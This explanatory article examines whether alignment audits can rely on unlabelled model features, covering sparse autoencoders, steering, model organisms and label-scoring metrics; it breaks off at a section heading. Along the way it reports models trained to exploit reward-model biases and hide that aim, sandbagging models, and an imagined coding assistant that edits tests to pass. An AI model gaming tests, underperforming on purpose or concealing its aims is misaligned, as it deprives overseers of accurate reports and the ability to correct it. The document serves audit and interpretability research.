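# Can alignment audits rely on model internals that have no clear human meaning?

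## What an auditor can see inside a language model

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for each possible next piece of text. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) points out that developers design the training process but almost never understand the mechanisms it produces. An alignment audit investigates whether a model has hidden or unintended behaviours or aims. The auditor can question the model and study its answers. With access to the model's files, the auditor can also record the numbers the model computes while producing an answer, and can change them during the computation. These numbers are unlabelled, and it is an open question how far an audit can rely on those that nobody can interpret.

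### From a token to an activation

Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model looks up each token in a table that holds a list of numbers for every token in its vocabulary. In a large model, each list has several thousand numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer computes an update for every token and adds it to that token's list. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026), a survey of methods for examining and altering model internals, describes this process as a running sum, which researchers call the residual stream. In each layer, the attention block brings in information from earlier tokens, so the list for "bank" can come out differently after "river" than after "loan". The feed-forward block then works on each token separately.

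An activation is the list of numbers at one layer of the model for one token. A model with 80 layers produces 40,000 activations when it processes a 500-token page. An auditor can save them all, but a person can't understand the raw numbers by reading them.

### Measuring along a direction

Examining one number, or one neuron, at a time to find what makes it large mostly fails, because single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things. Sharkey and colleagues trace the current approach to two hypotheses about why they do. The linear representation hypothesis is that a model encodes a concept as a direction in the space of activations, and that the concept is stronger the further the activation extends in that direction. The superposition hypothesis is that a model can hold many more concepts than an activation has numbers, because only a few concepts are present at any moment and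 their directions can overlap. The evidence supports the linear representation hypothesis for some concepts, but its strong form, which covers every concept, is false for at least some models.

A direction is a list as long as the activation, which one can picture as an arrow. The dot product measures an activation along it: multiply the two lists position by position and add up the results. Take an activation of only three numbers, h = (2, 1, 3), and the direction v = (0.6, 0.8, 0). This v is a unit vector, meaning that its length is one, since 0.6² + 0.8² = 1. Then

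h·v = 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 + 3 × 0 = 2

so the activation extends two units along v. A second activation, (4, −3, 3), contains larger numbers, but its dot product with v is 2.4 − 2.4 + 0 = 0. Nothing in it lies along v. Someone who looked only at the first number in each list would have ranked the two activations the wrong way round.

Researchers often obtain directions by contrasting two sets of activations. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the usual method for refusal, which takes the difference between the average activations on prompts the model should refuse and the average on harmless prompts. The same method gives directions for character traits. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes how developers can use these directions for monitoring. The dot product of a trait's direction with the activations at the last token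 of a prompt predicts how strongly the reply will show the trait, so a developer can flag the reply before the model generates it.

A direction made this way has a name from the start because someone chose the contrast. This also limits its use in an audit, since auditors can't write contrasting prompts for a flaw that nobody suspects.

### The sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no such suspicion. It is a small network that researchers train on a great many activations from one layer, and it learns a dictionary of directions from which it can rebuild each activation using only a few entries. It has two halves. The encoder turns an activation h into a list of strengths a, and the decoder turns the strengths back into an approximate activation ĥ:

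a = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec a + b_dec

The matrix W_enc has one row per dictionary entry, and multiplying it by h takes the dot product of h with each row. The constants b_enc shift the results, and the function σ sets the low ones to zero. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes SAEs trained for the Qwen3 models. In these SAEs, each entry has its own learned threshold, and σ leaves values above it unchanged. The decoder then multiplies each nonzero strength by its entry's direction, a column of W_dec, and adds the results to the constant b_dec. A feature is one dictionary entry, with its direction and its strength on each token.

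Training adjusts the matrices and constants to make this quantity small:

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖a‖₁

The first term is the squared gap between the activation and its reconstruction. The second is a penalty that adds up the feature strengths, weighted by the number λ. The penalty is needed because there are endless ways to rebuild an activation exactly from a dictionary that is typically 16 to 128 times larger, according to Zhang and colleagues, and most of them would reveal nothing. It favours solutions in which few features are active at once, in the hope that these features match the pieces the model itself works with.

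Some designs drop the penalty and keep only the K largest strengths. Suppose a dictionary contains the directions (0.6, 0.8, 0), (0.8, −0.6, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and all its other entries have strength zero here. With strengths 2, 1 and 3, the three directions rebuild h = (2, 1, 3) exactly. If K is two, the SAE keeps the strengths 3 and 2, so it reconstructs (1.2, 1.6, 3) and loses the remaining (0.8, −0.6, 0).

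Real dictionaries are much bigger. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) used one that the company Goodfire had trained on layer 50 of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. They found labels, which are short descriptions of what a feature represents, for 61,521 of its 65,536 features. The rest may lack labels because Goodfire removed many of the harmful features, which are the ones an auditor would most want.

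### What the reconstruction leaves out

The standard measure of what an SAE misses is the fraction of variance unexplained. It is the average squared error of the reconstruction divided by the average squared distance of the activations from their mean. A value of zero means the reconstruction is perfect, and a value of one means it is no better than always guessing the mean.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can explain almost all of the variance in a model's activations and still miss much of the variance outside one dominant direction. Many models produce a few enormous values in the same positions of the activation, so a single direction can carry up to 99.9% of the variance. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained SAEs on Qwen-2.5-7B that explained 99.96% of the variance. But only about 0.11% of the variance lay outside the dominant direction,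 and nearly all of the 0.04% that the SAEs missed was there. They therefore missed about a third of the variance outside that direction, or 33% by the paper's exact figures.

Another test is to replace the real activation with the reconstruction and measure how much worse the model predicts text. In a 2024 experiment on GPT-4 that Sharkey and colleagues cite, doing this with a dictionary of 16 million entries degraded the model to the level of one trained with a tenth of the computing power. A simple linear formula can predict much of the missing part from the activation, so the missing part isn't just noise. Gaps also depend on the text used for training. SAEs had good features for refusing harmful requests when trained on chat-formatted text, but not when trained on general text.

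Even when an SAE reconstructs activations well, the directions it finds may be wrong. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained four types of SAE on artificial activations of 100 numbers, built from 3,200 known directions, some common and some rare. All four explained 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true directions and the fourth 43%. The directions they recovered were almost all common ones. SAEs may do better on real models, but an SAE with this bias would tend to miss a rare hidden behaviour.

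Features can also change when researchers retrain the SAE from a different random start. Delisle and Tan ranked features by how much worse the model's predictions became without them. In five models, on average, 43.5 to 48 of the top 50 features had no counterpart in a second run, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 features picked at random. Removing the dominant direction before training largely fixed this for the top-ranked features, but 32% to 56% of all features in the dictionary, depending on the model, still failed to recur. An auditor who finds nothing alarming among the active features has therefore learned rather little about whether the model contains anything alarming.

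### Adding and removing a direction

A dot product shows that a signal is present. To find out whether the model's behaviour depends on it, researchers change the activation and let the model carry on from the altered numbers. The first basic intervention, steering, adds a scaled copy of the direction:

h → h + αv

With α = 3, the example becomes (2, 1, 3) + 3 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (3.8, 3.4, 3), and its dot product with v rises from 2 to 5. A negative α lowers the dot product, so α = −3 gives (0.2, −1.4, 3) and a dot product of −1.

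The second intervention removes whatever lies along the direction:

h → h − (h·v)v

In this example, removal gives (2, 1, 3) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (0.8, −0.6, 3), whose dot product with v is zero. The size of the change depends on the token. Removal doesn't change the earlier activation (4, −3, 3), because its dot product with v is already zero, whereas steering with α = 3 would shift it as far as any other activation. The formula only works if v is a unit vector. If v were twice as long, the formula would subtract four times the correct amount.

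Zhang and colleagues call interventions of this general kind the gold standard for locating the cause of a behaviour, since a signal can be strong without having any effect. The results still need careful interpretation when the intervention removes an SAE feature. The unstable features that Delisle and Tan found jointly reconstruct the dominant direction, and their other components appear to cancel one another out until one of the features is deleted. When the researchers left the dominant direction intact and deleted only the other components of the top 50 features, they still caused 88–100% of the damage done by removing those features whole, in the four models they tested. Some of the harm from removing a feature may therefore come from how the SAE divided up the activation, and may be weak evidence of what the model uses.

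### Audits, model organisms and auditing games

Auditors distinguish black-box tools, which use only a model's inputs and outputs, from white-box tools, which read or change its internals. In a black-box test, an auditor might write the first words of the model's answer and let it continue, or have the model write the user's next message instead of its own. White-box tools include steering and sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Real audits use both kinds. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic investigated why an early version sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) reports that evidence from activations led the team to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the responses.

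In a real audit nobody knows the right answer beforehand, which makes it hard to tell whether a tool works. Researchers therefore build model organisms, which are models they train to have a known flaw. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56 of them, trained not to confess, with 14 hidden behaviours that include flattery and a quiet preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, re-examined 19 organisms with the logit lens, a white-box tool that converts an activation from the middle of the model into guesses at the next token. The tool revealed the planted behaviour more clearly in organisms that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). A tool that fails on an organism that lost much of its general knowledge in training might therefore well do better on a model without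 that damage.

In an auditing game, one team prepares the models and a second team tries to find out what the first has planted, without being told. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) studies models that deliberately perform below their ability. In its trial round, the second team had 40 person-hours to examine five models, two sandbagging and three harmless. Without the harmless models, the second team could have succeeded by accusing every model.

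### A feature that nobody can describe

In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.3 70B to exploit the biases of reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. The model learned from invented documents that these systems give higher scores to answers with film recommendations, needless decimal places and about fifty other odd features. It began adding these features to its answers. After further training taught it to hide the reason, automated questioning almost never got the model to reveal it.

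The researchers used a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to find the 20 features with the highest total strength at the start of the model's replies. No short phrase describes everything that activates one of them, number 30277. It is active where the model recommends a film, writes that July has 31.0 days, or urges the user to vote. In the original model, before this training, it is active mainly on scientific and technical text, including chemistry terms, and also on text about machine learning.

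The researchers recognised the pattern because they had planted the flaw. An auditor who did not know about it would have found a chemistry feature that was also active on film recommendations, for no apparent reason. The researchers did not run an auditing game with this model, and they are unsure whether the feature would have helped a team uncover the hidden aim.

Suppose a feature is active every time a model misbehaves, but nobody can say what it represents. An auditor can still measure it on any token, add or remove it, and watch what the model does. Is that enough to report that something is wrong with the model, or to hold back its release?

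## What it means for a unit to be inspectable but not readable

People who call a unit of a model (a neuron, direction or feature) "interpretable" may mean that an auditor can locate it, measure it, change it, predict it from examples, or name it. A unit is inspectable if an auditor can locate, measure and change it. It is human-readable if it has a label that lets a person predict when it is active and what it does. A feature that nobody can describe may therefore still be inspectable. The conclusions an auditor can draw from it depend on which of these five things the auditor can do.

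### One imagined feature

Suppose a coding assistant sometimes edits the tests that check its code instead of fixing the code. Feature 812 in a sparse autoencoder (SAE) for one of the assistant's layers has no label. The figures that follow are made up.

Locating the feature means knowing its layer and its position in the dictionary, so that a colleague with the same files can find it again. The auditor learns very little about the model from this, because a retrained SAE might not have the feature.

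Next, the auditor measures the feature in 1,000 recorded sessions. The assistant edited the tests in 200 of them, and the feature was strongly active in 180 of those. It was also strongly active in 40 of the other 800. So 82% of the sessions with strong activity (180 of 220) involved test-editing, and the auditor may conclude that the feature correlates with test-editing in sessions like these. That percentage will be lower in ordinary use if test-editing is rarer there. For example, if the assistant edits tests in one session in a hundred, then in 10,000 sessions the feature will be strongly active in 90 with test-editing and 495 without, so only about 15% of the sessions with strong activity will involve test-editing. The feature might also respond to something harmless that often accompanies test-editing, such as long error messages.

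To test whether the feature affects the behaviour, the auditor removes its direction and runs the 1,000 tasks again. Test-editing falls from 200 sessions to 60. The auditor may conclude that something along this direction contributes to the behaviour if removing other features of similar strength doesn't have the same effect and the assistant still writes working code. The code check is needed because a model too damaged to find the test file would also stop editing it. Even if both checks pass, the auditor still doesn't know what else the feature does or which other tasks would activate it.

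A colleague then studies forty passages, half of which activate the feature, and guesses whether it is active on each of a hundred new ones. The colleague gets 85 right but can't explain how. This is good evidence that the feature follows a pattern a person can learn, and the colleague can write test cases that will probably activate it. But the skill is hard to put into an audit report, and nobody knows how well it works on text unlike the examples.

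Finally, someone proposes the label "the model can alter the check that will judge its work". If the label is right, the auditor can use it to look for problems in situations nobody has sampled, such as when the assistant fills in its own evaluation form or logs its own errors. But because the label goes beyond the cases that were measured, it can also be wrong. If the feature is inactive on evaluation forms, the label is wrong, but the correlation and the effect of removing the feature still hold.

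Auditors don't always gain these abilities in this order. An auditor who derives a direction from contrasting prompts starts with a name for it. An auditor can also name a feature after looking at its strongest examples and then fail to predict when it will activate on new text.

### Pointing to a feature and describing it

In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) measured prediction and naming separately in image models. They trained SAEs on six vision transformers, networks that process an image as a grid of patches, much as a language model processes tokens. Two had learned from labelled photographs. The other four (DINOv2, DINOv3, CLIP and SigLIP) were foundation models, which developers train on broad data for many uses.

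For each feature, participants saw an artificial image that activated it, nine photographs that activated it strongly, and heat maps showing where in each photograph it was active. Some participants then clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new photograph. Others wrote a short description of the feature and rated their confidence from one to five. The analysis used 13,400 responses from 377 people who passed practice and attention checks.

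A click scored 50 if it landed on a spot of average activity for that image, and up to 100 if it landed on the most active spot. Descriptions are harder to score because there is no known correct answer to compare them with. The researchers used CLIP, which can compare text with images, to measure how well each description matched the most active parts of the photographs. They also measured the similarity between different people's descriptions of the same feature. CLIP was one of the six models under test, which could bias the scores, but six alternative scorers gave broadly similar results.

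Click scores averaged well above chance for every model. The larger of the two models trained on labelled photographs scored 86, and the foundation models, which were about the same size, scored between 71 and 80. Models with higher click scores also tended to have better descriptions, with correlations of 0.84 for how well the descriptions matched the images and 0.82 for how much people agreed. These correlations compare only six model averages, so the two measures can still differ a good deal for single features. Colin and colleagues show some features that people could point to but described badly, and others that people described well but could not point to. An auditor who knows that a model's features are readable on average therefore still has to test the particular feature that matters.

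People's confidence was a poor guide to how well they understood a feature. DINOv2 had the highest average confidence, 3.68 out of 5, but came last on clicking and agreement and second to last on how well the descriptions matched. The differences in confidence were small, with all six averages between 3.38 and 3.68, but an auditor still shouldn't treat feeling that they understand a feature as evidence that they do.

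Even a prediction test can mislead, because people can do fairly well on it by learning what a unit does not respond to. Earlier studies showed people some images that activated a unit strongly and some that barely activated it, then asked which of two new images would activate it. Colin and colleagues repeated this test but replaced the strongly activating examples with moderately activating ones, which carried almost no information about the unit. People should have scored 50%, but they scored 60% on one model and 53.6% on another, apparently because the weakly activating examples helped them rule out one of the options.

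### Chess concepts without names

The participants in that study were members of the public who spent about ten minutes on the task. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) worked with four grandmasters who have held world championship titles. The researchers tested whether the grandmasters could learn unnamed directions from inside AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself and plays better than any human.

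Before each move, AlphaZero explores many possible continuations. The researchers compared the activations along a continuation it preferred with those along one it rejected, and searched for a direction v that separated the two:

minimise ‖v‖₁ such that v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ at every step t

The terms z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the activations at step t of the preferred and rejected continuations, respectively. Minimising ‖v‖₁ keeps most of the numbers in v at zero, much as the SAE's penalty does with feature strengths. As written, the formula also allows v to be zero everywhere, so a working version needs some margin between the two sides. The search uses no chess vocabulary. The researchers then checked whether an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero could learn each concept from examples, and this filter removed 97.6% of the candidates. They also removed 27.1% of the remainder because these directions fit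 AlphaZero's games no better than human games.

The grandmasters first solved puzzles that illustrated three or four of the surviving concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's calculations for the same puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. They never saw labels for the concepts. They chose AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 puzzles before studying the calculations and in 24 of 51 afterwards. All four improved, though one only from 6 of 16 to 7 of 15. Results improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

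The researchers tried to describe some of the concepts. They summarised one as "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board", while warning that such labels oversimplify. In a puzzle for another concept, AlphaZero moves a bishop to a square from which it will soon have to retreat. The grandmaster would have put the bishop on the retreat square straight away. But the detour provokes Black into a pawn move that weakens the king, which lets White sacrifice the queen later. A second puzzle for the same concept centres on a quiet queen move that prepares a pawn sacrifice on the other side of the board. Schut and colleagues concede that the link between the two puzzles may not be obvious. The grandmaster who studied this concept nevertheless went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four.

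The grandmasters seem to have learned something from directions that nobody could describe well, which is hard to explain if "unnamed" and "unreadable" mean the same thing. The evidence is thin, however. No comparison group studied other AlphaZero games, so the players may just have learned to look for stranger moves. The researchers acknowledge this possibility and call the study a proof of concept. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, an earlier version of the study by Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), also describes a player who chose AlphaZero's move before the lesson and rejected its move in a new puzzle afterwards. In other cases, players mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then played something else.

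An auditor would want to know whether people can tell when a direction is active, but the study scored players on whether they chose AlphaZero's move, which they could do without that ability. The study also tested whether amplifying a direction changes AlphaZero's play, but it used familiar strategic themes with human labels, so the test doesn't show that the newly discovered directions have the same kind of effect. An auditor could test more directly whether people can tell when a unit is active by asking them to predict its strength on new text and then computing it. But few auditors will have the equivalent of a grandmaster's training in whatever an unnamed unit in a language model is about.

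### Whether the computation divides into nameable parts

Researchers who try to label a model's features assume that those features have meanings to label. Smith (2024), in *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong*, separates two ideas that people in the field often treat as one. The first is the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that models represent all or nearly all concepts as directions in their activations. The second is that each direction has a single meaning that a person could understand without studying the rest of the model. If both were true, a large enough catalogue of labelled features would describe the whole computation, and an auditor could establish that a model was safe by checking the catalogue. Smith, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind and was writing in a personal capacity, accepts that many directions match simple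 concepts but doubts that all of them do.

One of Smith's examples is the counter in a computer program that repeats a step. The counter is a single variable with a precise function, but it doesn't correspond to anything in the program's input or output. Someone who looked only at the inputs for which the counter was high would probably see no pattern, but someone who had read the program would understand the counter immediately. If language models contain variables like this, people might fail to label one from examples of text even if an SAE found it exactly.

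A unit's apparent meaning can also depend on which text one examines. In small language models, Smith found features that seemed to track whether a noun was singular or plural in one type of sentence. But across a broad collection of text, the examples that activated these features most strongly suggested a narrower role. Smith holds that a feature's meaning is its use in the network, and that this use may differ between contexts.

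Some of what a model "knows" may have no unit at all, which is the most troubling possibility for an audit. A chess program can move its knights legally without any part of it representing the rule for knights, because many small mechanisms together produce only legal moves. A model might likewise pursue a goal that no part of it represents. An auditor who searched the activations for that goal would find nothing, even with better labels. In a later review of the post, Smith wrote that it should have stated more confidently that the strong feature hypothesis is wrong, and that researchers now use SAEs more as exploratory tools. An auditor can still find a worrying feature and act on it, but finding no worrying features is weaker evidence that the model is safe.

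There would be a problem with dictionaries even if every variable in the model had its own direction and a clear name. Take activations of only two numbers, one for furriness and one for size, and suppose that the model represents a bear as h = (0.6, 0.8). One part of the model recalls facts about bears, and it reads the activation along the direction (0.6, 0.8), which gives 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. Another part works out whether things fit through a door. It reads the activation along the size direction, (0, 1), which gives 0.8. The model uses both numbers. A dictionary, however, has to add up to the activation, and it can do so in two ways:

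h = 1 × bear

h = 0.6 × furriness + 0.8 × size

Using both at full strength gives 2h. Halving every strength brings the sum back to h, but then no strength equals the number that the model uses. An SAE that penalises total strength will use the bear, because its total is 1 instead of 1.4, and will give size a strength of zero even though the model is using it. The same could happen with a thousand animals and fifty attributes.

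Even if "bear" is only shorthand for a particular mixture of furriness and size, the shorthand is useful. With fifty attributes, describing the recall of facts about bears as a response to a precise mixture of all fifty would be accurate but almost impossible to follow. Apollo Research's *activation space interpretability may be doomed* argues that taking apart the activations of one layer in isolation is likely to yield features that explain the statistics of the activations, and these may differ from the features that the model's own computations use. So when an auditor can't label a feature, the feature may be a real variable that nobody yet understands, or it may be a by-product of the method.

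### Two arguments about whether an audit needs names

Someone who thinks that unnamed units are enough could argue as follows:

1. To detect misbehaviour, an auditor needs only a signal that correlates with it.
2. To remove misbehaviour, an auditor needs only a unit that causes it.
3. An auditor can find correlates and causes without naming them.
4. Therefore, an auditor can detect and remove misbehaviour without naming any units.

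Relying on a correlate is risky because the correlation may not last. If feature 812 actually responds to long error messages, it will miss an assistant that edits tests when there are no error messages. An auditor with an accurate name for the feature could have anticipated this. Auditors should test any signal under many conditions, whether or not it has a name, but it's hard to choose those conditions without some idea of what the signal responds to.

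The claim about causes also needs qualification. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* shows that altering an activation along a chosen set of directions can have the intended effect on behaviour through a different mechanism from the one the researchers had in mind. An auditor who removes a unit and sees the misbehaviour stop may therefore be wrong about how the model normally produces it. This may not matter to someone who only wants the misbehaviour to stop, as long as it also stops on tasks the auditor didn't try.

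An auditor can find a unit without naming it, but must first describe the misbehaviour. Somebody had to sort the coding assistant's sessions into honest ones and ones with edited tests before anyone could discover that feature 812 correlated with test editing.

Mechanistic anomaly detection is also meant to work without that description. The detector learns what normally happens inside the model in cases that people trust, and it flags outputs that the model produces for "unusual reasons". Jenner (2024), in *A gentle introduction to mechanistic anomaly detection*, points out that this doesn't require people to understand the reasons. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* gives the example of an AI system that predicts what security cameras will show in a vault containing a diamond. The system may predict a picture of the diamond because the diamond will still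 be there, or because someone will tamper with the cameras. The picture is the same in both cases, but the computation behind the prediction may differ, and a detector might pick up the difference even if nobody had thought of tampering.

An unusual computation isn't necessarily harmful, though. If the cameras showed the diamond under a new lamp, that would be unusual too. Filan (2023), introducing an interview with Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center, says that relating these anomalies to bad behaviour is one of the approach's core problems. The detectors in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* worked well on some tasks but not all.

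The argument on the other side starts from the purpose of an audit:

1. An audit looks for problems that nobody has specified in advance.
2. To find such a problem, an auditor must recognise it on meeting it.
3. To recognise a problem in a unit, an auditor must know what the unit means.
4. Therefore, units without known meanings are not enough for an audit.

Some audits look for a specific flaw. A developer may want to know whether a model deliberately underperforms on tests or flatters its users, and an auditor can collect examples of either. The argument applies only to more open-ended audits, which look for flaws nobody has specified in advance. A checklist of familiar flaws would probably not have included a habit of adding film recommendations to please a reward model.

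Requiring the auditor to recognise the problem in the unit itself is also too strict. An unexplained signal may justify a closer look, and the auditor can then recognise the problem by questioning the model or reading its transcripts. This works when there are few signals. A large model might produce thousands of unexplained signals, most of them harmless, and the auditor would then need a way to choose which to investigate.

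The most disputable premise is that recognition requires knowing what the unit means, at least if that knowledge has to come from a label. An auditor can learn a good deal about a unit from the behaviour it produces. Suppose the auditor increases feature 812 on fifty ordinary coding tasks and the assistant starts deleting tests that its code would have failed. Anyone who reads the transcripts can see what is wrong, although the feature still has no label. This fits Smith's view that functions give representations their meaning. The chess study suggests that people can also sometimes recognise a pattern from examples without naming it.

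This reply largely succeeds, which suggests that an auditor has to be able to describe the behaviour but not always the unit. Its limits are practical. Strong steering can push a model into behaviour it would never show otherwise, so the auditor still has to find cases where the behaviour occurs without steering. A flaw that depends on a rare trigger may not appear on any of the fifty tasks. Reading behaviour is also a lot of work, since trying each of the 65,536 features in Goodfire's SAE on fifty tasks would take about 3.3 million runs, each with a transcript to check. If the features have accurate labels, the auditor can start with the few whose labels mention tests or deception.

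## How features are given labels and how labels are scored

A person who spent five minutes on each feature would need nearly 5,500 hours to label the 65,536 features in Goodfire's sparse autoencoder (SAE), and some SAEs have millions of features. Researchers therefore have one language model write the labels and another test and score them, a practice they call automated interpretation. An auditor who relies on these labels needs to know what the score measures, because a label can score well and still be a poor guide to when the feature is active.

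The method began with neurons, when Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write and score labels for the neurons of GPT-2, an older and much smaller model (*Language models can explain neurons in language models*). OpenAI released labels for all 307,200 neurons. Just over 1,000 of these labels scored at least 0.8, where 1 is perfect, and the vast majority scored poorly. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) then built an open-source pipeline for SAE features, which tend to be easier to label than neurons (*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*). They put the cost of writing labels for a million features at $200.

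### Writing a label from examples

The pipeline first runs the model on 10 million tokens of web text and records where each feature is active. Features that are never active drop out at this point. In a dictionary of about 131,000 features for Google's Gemma 2 9B, these made up 15%. With text closer to the SAE's own training data, the share was only 1%, so most of them were inactive because the web text didn't contain whatever activates them. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes another protocol that skips a feature if its activity varies in fewer than 20 of 50,000 text fragments. A feature that responds only to the rare trigger of a hidden behaviour could easily be lost this way.

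For each remaining feature, the pipeline picks 40 passages of 32 tokens. It marks the active tokens, lists their activation strengths, and prompts a language model (Llama 3.1 70B) to describe briefly what the passages have in common. In the worked example included in the instructions, the marked words are "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye", and the label is "Common idioms in text conveying positive sentiment".

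The choice of passages can change the label. When shown the strongest passages for one feature, the model wrote a label about buffers, meaning things that separate or protect. When shown passages of all strengths, it wrote a label that also covered "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy. On new texts, in a test described below, the second label was 93% accurate and the first was 74% accurate. For another feature, the strongest passages produced the better label. It was clear, about food and leftovers, and 89% accurate, while the label from the wider sample was a vague one about prepositions and articles and was 54% accurate.

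The examples that activate a feature most strongly can also be unrepresentative. Meissen, Bouzid and colleagues (2026), who labelled features of image models in *Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts*, point out that a feature for pale staining in tissue samples may be most active on empty slides. No single way of choosing examples worked best on all three of their image collections.

Other researchers have changed how labels are written. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, use an AI agent that proposes competing labels and tests them with prompts designed to distinguish between them. The resulting labels were better than those written in one attempt. Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Regexes*, write labels in a structured language instead of free-form phrases, which makes them shorter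 and more consistent while keeping accuracy about the same.

### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

A label written from 40 passages is a hypothesis about how the feature behaves in all other passages. To test it, a second model, the scorer, uses the label to predict where the feature is active in new texts. The three main tests differ in what the scorer has to predict.

In simulation, the test that Bills and colleagues introduced, the scorer predicts a strength for every token. The score is the correlation between the true strengths a and the predicted strengths p, over all tokens in all the texts:

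r = Σ(a − ā)(p − p̄) / √[Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(p − p̄)²]

Here ā and p̄ are the averages of a and p. Perfect predictions score 1, and predictions unrelated to the true values score about 0. Predictions that are all double the true values still score 1, because correlation doesn't depend on scale.

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, gives the example of a feature that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". Suppose the label is just "the word 'stop'", which is too broad. Treating each word as a token, the true strengths for "we don't stop" might be 0, 0 and 8. The scorer predicts these values, and the label gets a score of 1. Now add "the bus stop", where the feature is inactive but the scorer again predicts 0, 0 and 8. The correlation between true and predicted strengths over all six tokens falls to 0.63. Researchers usually run simulation on a mix of the feature's strongest texts and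 random ones. Few random texts contain "stop", so the broad label would probably keep a high score.

In detection, which is simpler, the scorer reads the label and several whole texts, and answers yes or no to whether the feature is active somewhere in each text. In fuzzing, some tokens in each text are enclosed in markers, and the scorer answers whether the marked tokens fit the label. For a label about the tight end position in American football, the right answer is yes if "tight end" is marked and no if "defensive" is marked. Paulo and colleagues estimate that both tests cost less than a fifth as much as simulation.

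The same label can score very differently on different tests. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature whose label begins "Verbs that link a subject to additional information". The label scored 0.9 on fuzzing, where the scorer could match a marked "is" to it, but 0.43 on detection, which is worse than guessing. Linking verbs occur in many sentences, and the label doesn't help to pick out the ones where the feature is active. A label for web links with query parameters scored 0.97 on fuzzing but only 0.19 on simulation, where the scorer had to work out which parts of each link were active. An auditor who sees a single score should therefore find out which test produced it.

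### Precision, recall and rare features

Detection treats the label as a classifier, so the usual measures for classifiers apply. Let TP be the number of active texts that the scorer correctly calls active, and FN the number it misses. Let TN be the number of inactive texts it correctly calls inactive, and FP the number it wrongly calls active. Then

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

specificity = TN / (TN + FP)

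precision = TP / (TP + FP)

balanced accuracy = (recall + specificity) / 2

The label "the word 'stop'" has high recall and low precision. A label that mentions only "don't" has high precision but lower recall, because it misses "won't".

Precision falls when a feature is rare, for the same reason that the imagined feature 812 was a poorer sign of test-editing where test-editing was rare. Take a label with 80% recall and 90% specificity, first on a test set in which half the texts are active and then on ordinary text where the feature is active in 1% of cases:

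| | 200 texts, half active | 10,000 texts, 1% active |
|---|---|---|
| Active texts correctly called active | 80 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Inactive texts wrongly called active | 10 of 100 | 990 of 9,900 |
| Precision | 80/90 = 89% | 80/1,070 = 7.5% |
| Balanced accuracy | 85% | 85% |

Real features are often rarer than this. Paulo and colleagues report that most are active in less than 0.1% of the text they used. At 0.1%, the precision in this example would be 0.8%.

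Recall matters to an auditor who sees that the feature is active and reads the label to learn why. The label fits 80% of such texts. Precision matters to an auditor who uses the feature to detect whatever the label describes. If the label is "deception" and the scorer recognises deception correctly, the feature is active on only 7.5% of deceptive texts, so its being inactive on a given text would be almost no evidence of whether that text is deceptive.

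Accuracy, the share of correct answers, is not a useful score for rare features. In the second column it is 90%, but a label that matched nothing would get 99%. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) reports the F1 score for this reason. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low whenever either is low. It falls from 0.84 in the first column to 0.14 in the second.

Balanced accuracy has the opposite weakness, because it barely falls when a label is too broad. For a feature active on 100 of 10,000 texts, a label that covers those 100 and another 100 at random has a precision of only 50%, yet its balanced accuracy is 99.5%. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) tested 18 measures by taking a correct label and either doubling the number of examples it covers or removing half of them. A good measure should fall in both cases. Only five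 passed both tests, including F1 and ordinary correlation. Correlation failed when computed on a mixture of top and random examples, as is normal in simulation.

One remedy is to choose harder inactive texts. For the "stop" feature, these would be texts about bus stops. Delisle and Tan used inactive texts that activated another feature with a similar direction. They also had two models from different developers write labels and test only each other's.

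Even a correct label may not score 100%. Meissen and colleagues trained directions to detect known attributes of faces, such as glasses, then scored the attributes' true names as labels. These labels had an average F1 of 88%, because the directions didn't match the attributes perfectly.

### Scores that don't depend on the label

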